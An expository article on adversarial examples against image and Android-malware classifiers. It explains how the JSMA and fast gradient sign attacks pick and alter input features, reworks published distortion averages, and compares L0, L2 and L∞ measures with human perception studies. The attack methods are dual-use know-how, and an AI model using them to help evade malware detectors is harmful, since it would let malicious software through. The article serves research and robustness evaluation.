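# Distortion as a measure of adversarial examples: counting changed input features in images and malware

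## Classifiers, adversarial examples and the need to measure change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it, although its true class has not changed. The best-known cases are photographs. An attacker makes changes too faint for anyone to see, and a classifier that had recognised a vehicle now labels it an ostrich. Classifiers that separate malicious programs (malware) from harmless ones have the same weakness, and a wrong label can let malware through.

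Distortion measures how much an attacker altered an input. One common version is the percentage of input features, the separate numbers the classifier receives, that differ between the original and the altered input. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) set out this measure in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. They also believed that attacks that change few features would be especially useful against malware classifiers, because programs are harder to alter than images. Whether they were right depends on what a count of changed features measures, which depends on how images and programs are represented as features.

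### What a classifier receives and returns

A classifier is a function that takes a fixed-length list of numbers, called a feature vector, and returns one label from a fixed set. A neural network computes the label through layers of weighted sums, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the known labels of many examples.

Papernot and colleagues used greyscale images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 pixels by 28, and they flattened it into a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel's intensity. Their network returned ten numbers, one for each digit. These add up to 1, and people read them as probabilities. The label is the digit with the highest probability. For one clear 7, the network returned 0.99 for 7 and close to 0 for each of the other nine digits.

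In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) represented each Android app as a list of 0s and 1s. Each entry stood for a property that an app's code might show, such as a particular system call, the use of some piece of hardware or access to the internet, and was 1 if the app had that property. The list is very long and any single app has only a few of the properties, so nearly every entry is 0. The network returned two probabilities that add up to 1, one that the app is harmless and one that it is malicious.

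A pixel value can change slightly, such as from 0.40 to 0.41, while an entry in the app's list can only flip between 0 and 1. The 784 numbers also make up the whole image, so anyone can print them and look at the digit. The app's row of 0s and 1s is only a summary of the app and can't be run as a program.

### Adversarial examples, targeted and untargeted

Let x be the original feature vector and x′ the altered one. The perturbation is the difference between them, δ = x′ − x. It has the same length as x, with a 0 wherever the attacker did not change a feature. Each entry of δ is between −1 and 1 for the digit, and is −1, 0 or 1 for the app.

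*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for images with hardly perceptible changes that made a network give wrong answers. The term's meaning has since changed. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) recalled coining it while helping to write the 2013 paper, and admitted that the field had no agreed definition. He had come to prefer a wider definition, covering any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. His photograph of an apple inside a mesh bag qualifies because he looked for a setting that would fool the model.

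The apple example has no original image, so there is no δ to measure. Distortion only makes sense for the narrower idea of an adversarial example, which is still in official use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes adversarial examples as modified samples that stay similar to the original, for instance by some distance metric, but change the model's prediction.

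In a targeted attack, the attacker must make the classifier output a specific wrong label chosen in advance. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label is enough. Goodfellow's example of a targeted attack is an intruder at a door with face recognition, who must be mistaken for a person with access. Someone trying to evade a watch list only needs to be identified as someone else.

An untargeted attack is never harder than a targeted one, because an attacker can run a targeted attack towards every wrong label and keep the result closest to the original, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. A digit has nine wrong labels, and some are much easier to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner report separate results for the easiest target, the hardest and one picked at random. With only two classes the distinction between targeted and untargeted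 attacks disappears, as Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) note in their survey, *Adversarial Examples*. A malicious app has only one wrong label, "harmless". The attacker's goal therefore needs to be reported with distortion figures for digits, but not with those for two-class malware detection.

### The smallest change that works

The attacker's problem fits on one line. Let C(x) be the label the classifier gives to x, and t the label the attacker wants:

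minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) = t, where x + δ is a valid input.

The bars mean "the size of", by whatever measure one chooses. "Valid" means that the altered digit still consists of numbers between 0 and 1, and the altered app still consists of 0s and 1s. For an untargeted attack, C(x + δ) need only differ from the correct label. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem for images and measured δ by straight-line distance. In their general statement, Papernot and colleagues asked only for a measure "appropriate" to the inputs.

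Nobody can solve this exactly for a typical neural network. The perturbations that lead to label t form an irregular region, and a search can settle on one that is smaller than its neighbours without being the smallest of all. Szegedy and colleagues therefore minimised a substitute, c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t). The loss falls as the network gives t a higher probability, and the constant c sets how much weight the perturbation's size has relative to the loss. They searched over c for a small perturbation that still produced label t. A published "minimum" is thus the smallest change that one attack found, and a better attack may find a smaller one.

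Many researchers fix a budget, the largest distortion they will allow, and accept any perturbation within it that works, rather than searching for the smallest one. Yuan and colleagues sort attacks by which of these methods they use. Minimising gives a perturbation size for each input, while a budget gives a success rate, the share of attempted inputs for which the attack produced the intended wrong label.

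Early results showed that very small changes can fool a classifier. Szegedy and colleagues made 64 adversarial examples for AlexNet, an image-recognition network, with an average change of about 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. They calculated this as the square root of the mean squared change and called it "distortion", so the word has stood for more than one quantity from the start. Such small changes work because δ is chosen carefully, and random noise does far less damage. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, the images became hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations made for the model reduced its accuracy to 0% with an average change of about 0.06.

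### Why the change has to be small

If there were no limit on δ, the attacker could take a picture of a 3, subtract all of it and add a genuine picture of a 7. The classifier would correctly output "7", as the attacker wished. Similarly, anyone can turn a malicious app into a harmless one by replacing all its code with a calculator's.

The one-line problem lacks a condition that x + δ has the same true class as x. No one can write that condition as a formula, since anyone who could compute the true class would not need a classifier. Researchers limit the size of δ instead. Szegedy and colleagues started from the premise that a small perturbation cannot change what object an image shows. Goodfellow describes the limit as a way to save labour: people are slow and expensive judges, so the researcher gives everything within a certain distance of the original the same label.

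On this view, the limit on a perturbation's size serves mainly to preserve the input's true class. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that researchers want perturbations small so that nobody will notice them. He would make the limit as large as possible, as long as the true class stays the same. A 3 covered in visible specks is still a 3, and a classifier that reads it as a 7 is still wrong. Avoiding notice is an additional requirement for some attackers.

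For digits, small distortion is only a rough stand-in for an unchanged class. Goodfellow looked for pairs of MNIST digits that lie close together but belong to different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The pair with the fewest differing pixels differed in 63 of 784, about 8%. By contrast, random noise that changed all 784 pixels, each by at most 0.3, left a digit in its class. A limit on the number of changed pixels that allowed the noisy digit would therefore allow any image, including real digits of other classes.

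The true class of an image is roughly what people see in it. Goodfellow adds that people also fall for optical illusions, so their judgement is only the best available approximation to the truth. For malware, the true class depends on what the program does. Grosse and colleagues replace the requirement that an image look the same with "equivalent functional behavior". Carlini and Wagner argue that if slight changes leave a file malicious but make the classifier label it benign, the classifier has failed at its only purpose.

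The standard for malware is that the program still does the same things, regardless of how many features change. An attacker could alter hundreds of features and meet this standard, or alter one and fail it by breaking the program. The argument that a small change leaves an input in the same class relies on how people see images, so it does not automatically apply to programs.

A broader objection is that real attackers do not have to make small changes. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that the rules in most of the literature on defences against perturbations fail to capture real security concerns. Goodfellow largely agrees. He calls the game of bounded changes the "drosophila" of the field, a convenient subject for basic research, and warns against mistaking it for a model of actual attacks. That seems right, so a small distortion is primarily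 evidence about the classifier, and any conclusion about an attacker's prospects needs a separate argument.

### How gradients reveal influential features

With 784 pixels to choose from, an attacker needs a way to tell which ones matter. The usual tool is the gradient, which is a list of partial derivatives, one for each pixel. Each partial derivative is the rate at which one output of the network, such as the probability of a 7, rises when that pixel gets slightly brighter and the others stay the same. Slightly brightening a pixel with a large positive entry raises the output, brightening one with a large negative entry lowers it, and brightening one with an entry near 0 has little effect at that point. Developers already use gradients in training to see how the error depends on the weights. An attacker who knows the weights can hold them fixed and run much the same calculation on the input.

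Papernot and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs and one output. They trained it to compute logical AND, returning 1 only when both inputs round to 1. For the inputs 1 and 0.37, the network returned 0.11, close to the correct answer of 0. For 1 and 0.43, the correct answer is still 0, but the network returned 0.95. Plotted over all possible inputs, the derivative of the output with respect to the second input has a sharp ridge around this point and is nearly flat where either input is close to 0. An attacker can therefore tell that a small change to the second input will be enough to change the answer if that input starts at 0.4, but not if it starts at 0.

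There are very different ways to use this information. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, move every pixel by the same tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient of the network's error:

δ = ε · sign(gradient of the error with respect to x).

Goodfellow and colleagues use a weighted sum to explain why small changes to every feature can change a classifier's label. If there are n features and the weights have an average magnitude of m, then a step of ε in the right direction on every feature moves the sum by ε·m·n. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, that comes to 78.4m. Changing a single pixel from black to white moves the sum only by that pixel's weight. Many individually negligible changes can therefore have a large combined effect, which grows with the number of features. In one demonstration, altering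 a photograph with an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, changed the network's label. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that it makes no sense for a classifier to respond to differences finer than the precision of its input.

Papernot and colleagues instead computed the derivative of each of the ten outputs with respect to each of the 784 pixels, and changed only the few pixels with the strongest effect. This attack is now known as the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA).

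The gradient is a less accurate guide for an app's binary features, because it describes the effect of very small changes and a binary feature can only switch between 0 and 1. Vassilev and colleagues count continuous values as an advantage of images, since gradient methods apply to them directly. With binary features, an attacker can use the gradient to rank which features to change, but then has to run the classifier again to check whether the change had the predicted effect.

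All of this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals. Goodfellow describes how attackers get around this by training their own model to imitate the target's outputs and computing gradients on the copy. Adversarial examples that fool the copy often fool the target as well.

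One perturbation may shift nearly all of an image's 784 pixels very slightly, while another drives a handful to full brightness. Which one changes the image more depends on whether one counts the changes or adds up their sizes. It also depends on whose standard applies, since a person can judge a digit by eye but not whether a program still works. For an attacker, any pixel in a digital image is as easy to alter as any other, but each altered feature in an app must correspond to a real change in software that still has to run, and some of those changes may be much harder to make than others.

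## Distortion as the percentage of features changed

For an original x and an altered x′ with n features each, the measure that Papernot and colleagues set out is

distortion = 100 × (number of features where x′ differs from x) / n.

Researchers call the number of changed features the L0 count. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so each changed pixel adds about 0.13% to the distortion, and 32 changed pixels come to 4.08%. Distortion doesn't measure how far a feature moved, so a pixel that goes from 0.40 to 0.41 counts the same as one that goes from black to white. The sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues therefore has a distortion close to 100%, because it moves every pixel by a tiny amount.

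### The cap and the two averages

The 2015 paper uses "distortion" for three different numbers, and confusing them can cause an error of more than a factor of three.

The largest is the maximum distortion, written Υ (a capital upsilon), which is the budget the experimenter sets before the attack starts. It was 14.5% in the main experiment. The other two are averages of the distortion the attack introduced within that budget. The average over all attempts, including those that used up the budget and still failed, was 4.44%. The average over successful attempts only, written ε, was 4.02%.

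The paper's abstract gives ε, as do later papers that cite the result, such as Combey, Loison and colleagues' *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020). This ε is unrelated to the ε in the sign method, which is the amount added to or subtracted from each pixel. Υ is a whole number of features in the paper's general description of the attack, but a percentage in the MNIST experiment.

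### How JSMA scores a pixel

JSMA is a targeted attack, meaning that the attacker chooses the wrong label he wants the network to give, such as 7 for a clear 0. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes attacks of this kind as a two-step loop. The attacker estimates how sensitive the output is to each feature, then uses the estimates to select a perturbation. He repeats both steps on the altered input until the network gives the label he wants.

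For the sensitivity step, JSMA computes the network's Jacobian, a table of 7,840 derivatives with one for each combination of pixel and digit. Papernot and colleagues call this the forward derivative. JSMA first computes each pixel's effect on the first layer, then uses the chain rule to carry that effect through each later layer to the outputs. This requires the network's weights but not its training data. JSMA recomputes the Jacobian in every round because the derivatives change as the image changes.

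The selection step turns the table into a score for each pixel. The full set of scores is the saliency map. For pixel i, let aᵢ be the rate at which the output for the target digit rises as the pixel gets brighter, and let bᵢ be the sum of the same rates for the nine other digits. Then

score(i) = 0 if aᵢ < 0 or bᵢ > 0, and otherwise score(i) = aᵢ × |bᵢ|.

The two sign conditions discard any pixel that, when brightened, would lower the output for 7 or raise the sum of the other nine outputs. Because bᵢ is a sum, a pixel that raises the output for one of the other digits can still pass if it lowers the rest by more. Multiplying the two rates gives the highest scores to pixels that strongly raise the output for 7 and strongly lower the sum of the others.

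To check the saliency map, Papernot and colleagues ran JSMA on an entirely black image, once for each target digit. When the target was 0, 2, 3 or 5, the pixels that JSMA brightened formed a recognisable picture of that digit, so the map does find pixels that matter for the class.

### Why the pixels come in pairs

Few single pixels pass both sign conditions, so JSMA scores pixels two at a time. It adds up the a values of the two pixels, adds up their b values, and applies the same conditions to the sums. Papernot and colleagues give an example with two pixels that each fail alone:

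| | a (target digit) | b (other nine digits) | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel p | 5 | 0.1 | No, b is above 0 |
| Pixel q | −0.5 | −6 | No, a is below 0 |
| p and q together | 4.5 | −5.9 | Yes, with a score of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55 |

Brightening pixel p would strongly raise the target digit's output, but it is disqualified because it would also slightly raise the outputs of the other digits. Brightening pixel q would strongly lower the other digits' outputs, but it is disqualified because it would also slightly lower the target's. Together they are a very good choice, because each pixel's strong effect outweighs the other's small unwanted one. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) gives much the same explanation for using pairs, which is that the sum over the other classes often has the wrong sign for a single pixel and reduces its score to zero.

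Larger groups would allow more of this compensation, but searching them would take far more computation, because 784 pixels form 306,936 pairs and about 80 million groups of three.

The problem that pairs solve arises because Papernot and colleagues take their derivatives from the network's raw scores. A network like this one first computes a raw score for each digit and then converts the ten scores into probabilities. They avoid the probabilities because the conversion produces extreme derivative values that make the map less accurate. If they had used the probabilities, b would always be exactly −a, because probabilities add up to 1 and the other nine digits together lose whatever the target gains. Any pixel that passed one condition would then also pass the other.

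The choice between raw scores and probabilities can have a large effect on the count. Carlini and Wagner treat the two versions as separate attacks because Papernot and colleagues used raw scores in their main attack but probabilities against networks trained with their own defence. Wiyatno and Xu ran both versions on an MNIST network with no cap, counting only the easiest target for each image. Both always succeeded, but the version with raw scores changed 52.0 pixels on average, compared with 17.9 for the version with probabilities. The 2015 paper, by contrast, reports better results with raw scores.

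Combey and colleagues suggest why. Suppose a network gives one digit a probability of 0.50, the target 0.49, a third digit 0.01 and the rest 0. Only the digit at 0.50 is worth pushing down, but the sum b gives equal weight to every digit except the target, including those already at 0. Combey and colleagues therefore weight each of these derivatives by the digit's probability. On their MNIST test images, this cut the average number of changed pixels from 44.6 to 38.1 and raised the success rate from 87.3% to 97.0%.

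### Changing the pixels and stopping

Once JSMA has found the best pair, it adds a fixed amount θ (theta) to both pixels. Papernot and colleagues set θ to +1, which takes any pixel to its maximum value. JSMA then removes the two pixels from the search, recomputes the Jacobian for the altered image and looks for the next pair. A reversed version darkens pixels instead.

The loop ends as soon as the network outputs the target label, which counts as a success. It also ends if the attack reaches the cap on rounds or has no pixels left to change.

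Papernot and colleagues describe JSMA as a best-first search without backtracking. It changes the pair of pixels that looks best at each step and never undoes a change, even if later changes make it unnecessary. Because it changes pixels two at a time, it also alters a second pixel in the last round even when one would have been enough. A successful example may therefore contain more changes than it needs.

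### From a cap of 14.5% to 112 pixels

The program enforces the cap by counting rounds. Each round changes two pixels, so the number of rounds it allows is

⌊784 × Υ / (2 × 100)⌋,

where the brackets mean "round down". With Υ = 14.5 the expression inside them is 56.84, which gives 56 rounds. The attack can therefore change at most 112 pixels, and 112 out of 784 is 14.29%. No example in the experiment can have a distortion between 14.29% and the nominal 14.5%. The figure of 14.29% turns up again in the paper as the distortion below which people could still read most of the altered digits.

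The number of rounds determines the number of changed pixels only because θ is +1. With a smaller θ, a pixel would still be below its maximum after one change, so it would stay in the search and could be chosen again. 56 rounds might then change far fewer than 112 pixels.

Papernot and colleagues chose a 14.5% cap on distortion after trying different caps. They found that 97.1% of attempts succeeded with less distortion than that, and that larger caps hardly raised the success rate. This result comes from one attack on one network, so there is no particular reason to use the same cap for other data.

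Software libraries have kept the cap, with small differences. CleverHans, a widely used collection of attack code, expresses it as a fraction called gamma, so 14.5% becomes 0.145. Another library, adversarial-attacks-pytorch, rounds up the number of iterations, so the same setting allows 57 iterations and 114 changed pixels, or 14.54%, which is slightly over the cap.

### The MNIST experiment

Papernot and colleagues attacked a version of LeNet, an early and much-studied design for reading handwritten digits. Their version filtered and shrank the image twice, then passed the result through a layer of 500 units to ten outputs. It labelled 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly.

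The first experiment used ten images, one of each digit, with no cap on distortion. It tested all nine wrong labels for each image, and all 90 attempts to produce them succeeded. The easiest attempt needed a change to one pair of pixels, a distortion of 0.26%, and the hardest needed changes to 108 pixels, or 13.78%. The average distortion was 4.06%.

The main experiment used 10,000 images from each of MNIST's training, validation and test sets. With nine target classes per image, that made 270,000 attempts, each with distortion capped at 14.5% and θ = +1.

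| Source of the images | Success rate | Average distortion, all attempts | Average distortion, successes (ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 97.05% | 4.45% | 4.03% |
| Validation set | 97.19% | 4.41% | 4.01% |
| Test set | 97.05% | 4.45% | 4.03% |
| Overall | 97.10% | 4.44% | 4.02% |

An ε of 4.02% means changing about 32 of the 784 pixels. The attack took less than a second per example, and around 7,800 attempts failed. It worked equally well on images the network had trained on and on images it had never seen.

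### The two averages do not quite fit

A reader can check the two averages against each other. A failed attempt normally runs until it has used all 56 rounds, so its distortion is 14.29%. If 97.10% of attempts succeeded with an average of 4.02% and the rest failed at 14.29%, the average over all attempts should be

0.971 × 4.02 + 0.029 × 14.29 = 3.90 + 0.41 = 4.32%.

The published figure is 4.44%. The gap is only about one pixel per image, but rounding can't explain it. The failures can't explain it either, because their average distortion would have to be 18.5%, well above the cap.

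The most likely explanation is that the average over successes was divided by the wrong number. A record of code changes on mlcodepatterns includes a few lines from a 2017 CleverHans tutorial that are meant to average the distortion "for successful samples only". The code multiplies each attempt's distortion by 1 if it succeeded and by 0 if it failed, then takes the mean of the whole list. The failures add nothing to the total but are still counted in the divisor, so the result is too low.

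If the 2015 figures came from the same calculation, the published ε is already the successes' contribution to the overall average, and only the failures' contribution has to be added. For the training set, this gives 4.03 + 0.0295 × 14.29 = 4.45%, which is the published number. The validation and test sets also match to the second decimal place. This is an inference from the arithmetic, because the paper does not show how the averages were computed. If it is right, the true average over successes is 4.02 / 0.971 = 4.14%, or between 32 and 33 pixels, and the main result barely changes.

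The slip would be harmless in 2015 because nearly every attempt succeeded, but it matters much more when most attempts fail. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) reports both averages for JSMA on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each. The network was large, and its developers had trained it to resist small changes to every pixel. Each row covers ten images and nine targets per image, and the last column divides the printed average over successes by the success rate.

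| Cap | Success rate | Average, all attempts | Average, successes, as printed | Average, successes, if corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 0.8% | 0.19% | 0.58% |
| 2% | 58% | 1.3% | 0.51% | 0.88% |
| 3% | 81% | 1.5% | 0.99% | 1.22% |
| 4% | 86% | 1.7% | 1.14% | 1.33% |
| 5% | 89% | 1.8% | 1.28% | 1.44% |

As printed, the averages over successes are too low to produce the overall average in any of the five rows. With the correction, they produce it in four rows and miss slightly in the 3% row (1.56% against a printed 1.5%). The paper took the design of its small comparison network from the CleverHans tutorials, so it may well have used the tutorial's averaging code too. In the row with a 1% cap, the correction raises the average number of changed features from about 6 to about 18. Anyone comparing distortion figures from this period should check that the averages are consistent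 with the success rate.

### How the average moves with the cap, the network and the code

In the same table, the corrected average over successes more than doubles as the cap rises from 1% to 5%, although the network, the images and the attack stay the same. No correction removes this effect, because a looser cap lets harder cases succeed, and these need more changes and raise the average. An ε therefore means little without its cap and success rate. Ninety attempts per row is a small sample, but the direction of the effect follows from the definition.

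The average over all attempts is also flawed, because it counts each failure at the cap, as if a few more pixels would have been enough, when the attack might have needed hundreds more or might never have worked. Neither problem is serious when 97% of attempts succeed, which is the best reason to take the 2015 averages for that network at close to face value.

Results differ on other networks. Combey and colleagues ran JSMA on their own LeNet-5 network with the same 14.5% cap and θ. They used the CleverHans code, attacked only images that the network had labelled correctly, and left out pixels that were already at full brightness. On the MNIST training images, 87.68% of attempts succeeded, with an average of 44.3 changed pixels (5.7%). On the test images, the figures were 87.34% and 44.6. The success rates were almost ten percentage points lower than in 2015, and each success took about twelve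 more pixels on average.

Combey and colleagues stress that their result does not contradict the earlier one, and attribute the difference to their network being better. To support this, they trained a second, less accurate network and attacked the first 1,000 test images, with a success rate of 96.7%. The second run shows that the 2015 success rate is reproducible, but accuracy is a less convincing explanation for the difference. The 2015 network classified 99.41% of the test images correctly, which is closer to Combey and colleagues' first network (99.49%) than to their second (98.94%). It resembles the second network only in its accuracy on the training images, which was 98.93%. Whatever the cause, the same attack's success rate can differ by nine percentage points between two networks whose test accuracy differs by about half a point.

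The success rate also depends on the implementation. In a GitHub bug report, one version of JSMA succeeded in 72.3% of attempts, while the CleverHans version succeeded in 95% on the same network. According to the bug report, success rates under a cap of 10% of pixels should not be compared with the 2015 results, which allowed 14.5%.

### Why each pixel goes to full brightness

Papernot and colleagues chose θ = +1 to change as few features as possible, and they found that smaller values of θ increased the number of changed features. This is expected from the method, because raising a pixel by 0.1 instead of 1 has roughly a tenth of the effect on the output, so the attack needs more rounds. The Jacobian changes slightly each round, and a different pair of pixels may then have the highest score, which spreads the changes over more pixels. The L0 count treats every changed pixel the same, even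 one that moved by only 0.1, so moving an already changed pixel further does not raise the count.

Wiyatno and Xu measured the effect on MNIST with their own variant of JSMA, which can brighten or darken pixels and counts any wrong label as a success. With full steps of 1, it changed 14.9 pixels on average. They then used steps of 0.1 and limited the total change to each pixel to 0.5. The average rose to 31.5 pixels, and the success rate fell from 100% to 98.2%. Part of the increase must come from the limit of 0.5, because once a pixel reaches it, the attack has to change other pixels instead. These counts are lower than the 32 pixels reported in 2015 partly because it is easier to cause any wrong label than a chosen one.

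Taking small steps instead of full ones roughly doubled the distortion measured as the percentage of features changed, but it reduced the straight-line distance between the original and the altered image from 3.04 to 1.71. Wiyatno and Xu also observed informally that digits altered in smaller steps looked more like the originals.

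## Number of changes, size of changes and what people notice

The smaller steps in Wiyatno and Xu's attack made its perturbations larger by one measure and smaller by another.

### Four measures of one perturbation

Write δᵢ for the change to feature i. Four measures are in common use:

- L0 = the number of features where δᵢ is not 0
- L1 = Σ |δᵢ|, the sum of the absolute changes
- L2 = √(Σ δᵢ²), the straight-line distance
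- L∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest single change

L1, L2 and L∞ all come from one formula, which Carlini and Wagner give as

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

Setting p to 1 or 2 gives L1 or L2. As p approaches infinity, the largest change dominates the sum and the result approaches L∞. At p = 0 the formula is undefined because the outer exponent would be 1/0. Dropping that exponent and letting p approach 0 gives the number of changed features, because |δᵢ|ᵖ approaches 1 for each feature that changed and stays at 0 for the rest.

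L0 is not a norm, although people often call it one. Doubling every entry of δ must double its norm, but if 32 entries are nonzero, L0 stays at 32. L0 does work as a distance between two images. It is 0 only when they are identical, and going from one to the other by way of a third image never lowers the count.

The measures can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. For example, changing 32 pixels of a 784-pixel digit by 1.0, roughly what JSMA did on average in 2015, affects fewer pixels than changing every pixel by 0.1, but changes each affected pixel by more.

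| Measure | 32 pixels changed by 1.0 | All 784 pixels changed by 0.1 | Smaller perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 32 | 784 | 32 pixels |
| L1 | 32 | 78.4 | 32 pixels |
| L2 | √32 ≈ 5.66 | √7.84 = 2.8 | All pixels |
| L∞ | 1 | 0.1 | All pixels |

The results for L1 and L2 depend on the choice of 0.1 as the size of each pixel's change. If every pixel changes by ε, L1 is 784ε and L2 is 28ε. When ε is above about 0.2, the change to all pixels is the larger one in both L1 and L2, and when ε is below about 0.04, it is the smaller one in both. The comparison in L0 and L∞ stays the same for any ε between 0 and 1, because L0 depends only on the number of changed pixels and L∞ only on the largest change. The measures can disagree less for an app's 0/1 features, since every change has the same size.

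### How the limit shapes the attack

For small changes to an image, a network's error rises by roughly Σ gᵢδᵢ, where δᵢ is the change to pixel i and gᵢ is the gradient entry for that pixel. An attacker who wants the largest rise will choose a different δ for each kind of limit on the changes.

Under an L∞ limit of ε, moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far any other can move, so the attacker should move every pixel by the full ε. This is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. Under an L2 limit, the attacker should move each pixel in proportion to its gradient entry. Under an L1 limit, he should move the pixel with the largest entry as far as it can go before changing another. If the limit is a count of k pixels, he should pick the k pixels that help the attack most and push each of them all the way to black or white, which is close to what JSMA does.

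For a classifier that computes a single weighted sum, the fast gradient sign method finds the most damaging perturbation within the L∞ limit, ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a neural network, the method only approximates the most damaging perturbation, but at the same ε a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. When they included such examples in training a similar network, the error rate on them fell to 17.9%.

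An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that an MNIST pixel means little more than "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should cope with changes of less than half the range. They added that people read the altered digits easily. The perturbation's L2 norm can reach 7.0, though, which exceeds the 5.66 for 32 fully changed pixels.

The method needs only one gradient calculation per image. Carlini and Wagner point out that it is designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest perturbation that works. Kurakin and colleagues later improved on it by taking several smaller steps and keeping the total change to each pixel within ε.

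### The case for each measure

Papernot and colleagues favoured L0 because each altered feature may require more work from an attacker. The case for L∞ follows from Goodfellow and colleagues' point about the precision of the input. An 8-bit image file rounds each pixel separately, however many pixels there are. This gives a natural starting value for a limit on the largest change, but not for a limit on the number of changes. According to Carlini and Wagner, Goodfellow and co-authors called L∞ the optimal measure in other work.

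Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric perfectly measures what looks similar to people. They left the search for a better one to others and built separate attacks for L0, L2 and L∞. One of their results shows that L0 can be a very poor guide to visibility. They fooled Inception v3, an image classifier, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Nobody can see such a change, even if it affects every pixel.

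The attacker's effort and the precision of a file have little to do with human eyesight. Finding out how people perceive altered images requires showing them the images.

### Whether people could still read the digits

In 2015, Papernot and colleagues showed MNIST digits, some original and some altered, to 349 participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants said whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one.

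For the baseline, 74 participants looked at 222 unaltered images and named the right digit for 95.3% of them. Another 184 participants saw 1,707 images with different amounts of distortion, all made by raising pixels to full brightness. They named the right digit about 90% of the time when distortion was below 14.29%, but only 71% of the time when it was above that level.

A separate test with 203 participants and 5,355 images varied the intensity, meaning how far each changed pixel moved. Accuracy was 95% overall. It dropped to about 90% when pixels moved by the full range in either direction, and for changes of up to 0.7 it was essentially the same as for unaltered digits. People therefore respond to the size of the changes, which the L0 count leaves out. (The three groups add up to 461 people rather than 349. The paper does not explain this, but some participants probably took part more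 than once.)

Below the threshold, participants' accuracy fell from 95.3% to 90%, which means about twice as many mistakes, though Papernot and colleagues called them only slightly less accurate. They also concluded that people cannot perceive the perturbation, but the study does not support this, because they asked participants which digit an image showed, not whether it looked altered. A 3 with thirty white specks on it can be easy to read even though it obviously looks strange. The study does support the claim that these changes usually leave a digit's true class intact, which is the main reason for limiting distortion.

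The result is harder to apply to photographs. An MNIST digit has a few thick strokes on a plain background and only ten possible answers, and scattered specks seldom hide a stroke. A photograph has colour, fine detail and smooth areas such as sky, where a single bright pixel can stand out. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020) observe in *GreedyFool* that attacks that change only a few pixels of a photograph are usually clearly visible. The 14.29% threshold and the 90% accuracy therefore can't replace a test on photographs.

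### Close images that look different

The 14.29% threshold also has a limitation for digits, because JSMA chose all the pixels. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked more generally whether a small Lp distance is necessary or sufficient for two images to look alike, and concluded that it is neither.

Earlier work on rotated and shifted pictures had already shown that two images can look almost the same to a person even when their pixel values differ greatly. Moving a photograph slightly, for example, changes nearly every pixel value. Sharif and colleagues measured two such cases, a dog that a network then labelled a cat and a horse that it labelled a truck. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 numbers in each image had changed. The L2 distance was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the L∞ distance was at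 least 0.87 out of 1.

Sharif and colleagues ran three experiments, with 399 participants in total, to test whether a small distance between two images is enough for them to look alike. Each participant labelled either unaltered images, images altered to fool a network, or images altered to fool people as well. No one saw two versions of the same image. If separate groups gave an image and its altered version different labels, the researchers took this as proof that the two did not look alike.

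In the L0 experiment, JSMA produced the images meant to fool only the network. With a cap of 15% of the pixels, it succeeded on 68 of 75 digits and changed 4.90% of the pixels on average. To fool people too, a team member edited all 75 digits by hand in a photo editor, checking the network's output and trying to change as few pixels as possible. These edits changed 4.48% of the pixels on average, or about 35 pixels. The L2 and L∞ experiments used small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. In these, Sharif and colleagues held the distance constant and used SSIM, a formula for the structural similarity of two images, to steer some perturbations towards looking like the original and others away from it.

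| Measure and images | Limit or average distance | People's accuracy, unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, digits | 4.90% and 4.48% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, photographs | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, photographs | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The 3% for hand-edited digits is the most striking figure. Sharif and colleagues found that the majority answer was wrong for all 75 images. The participants were also confident, with an average rating of 4.19 out of 5.

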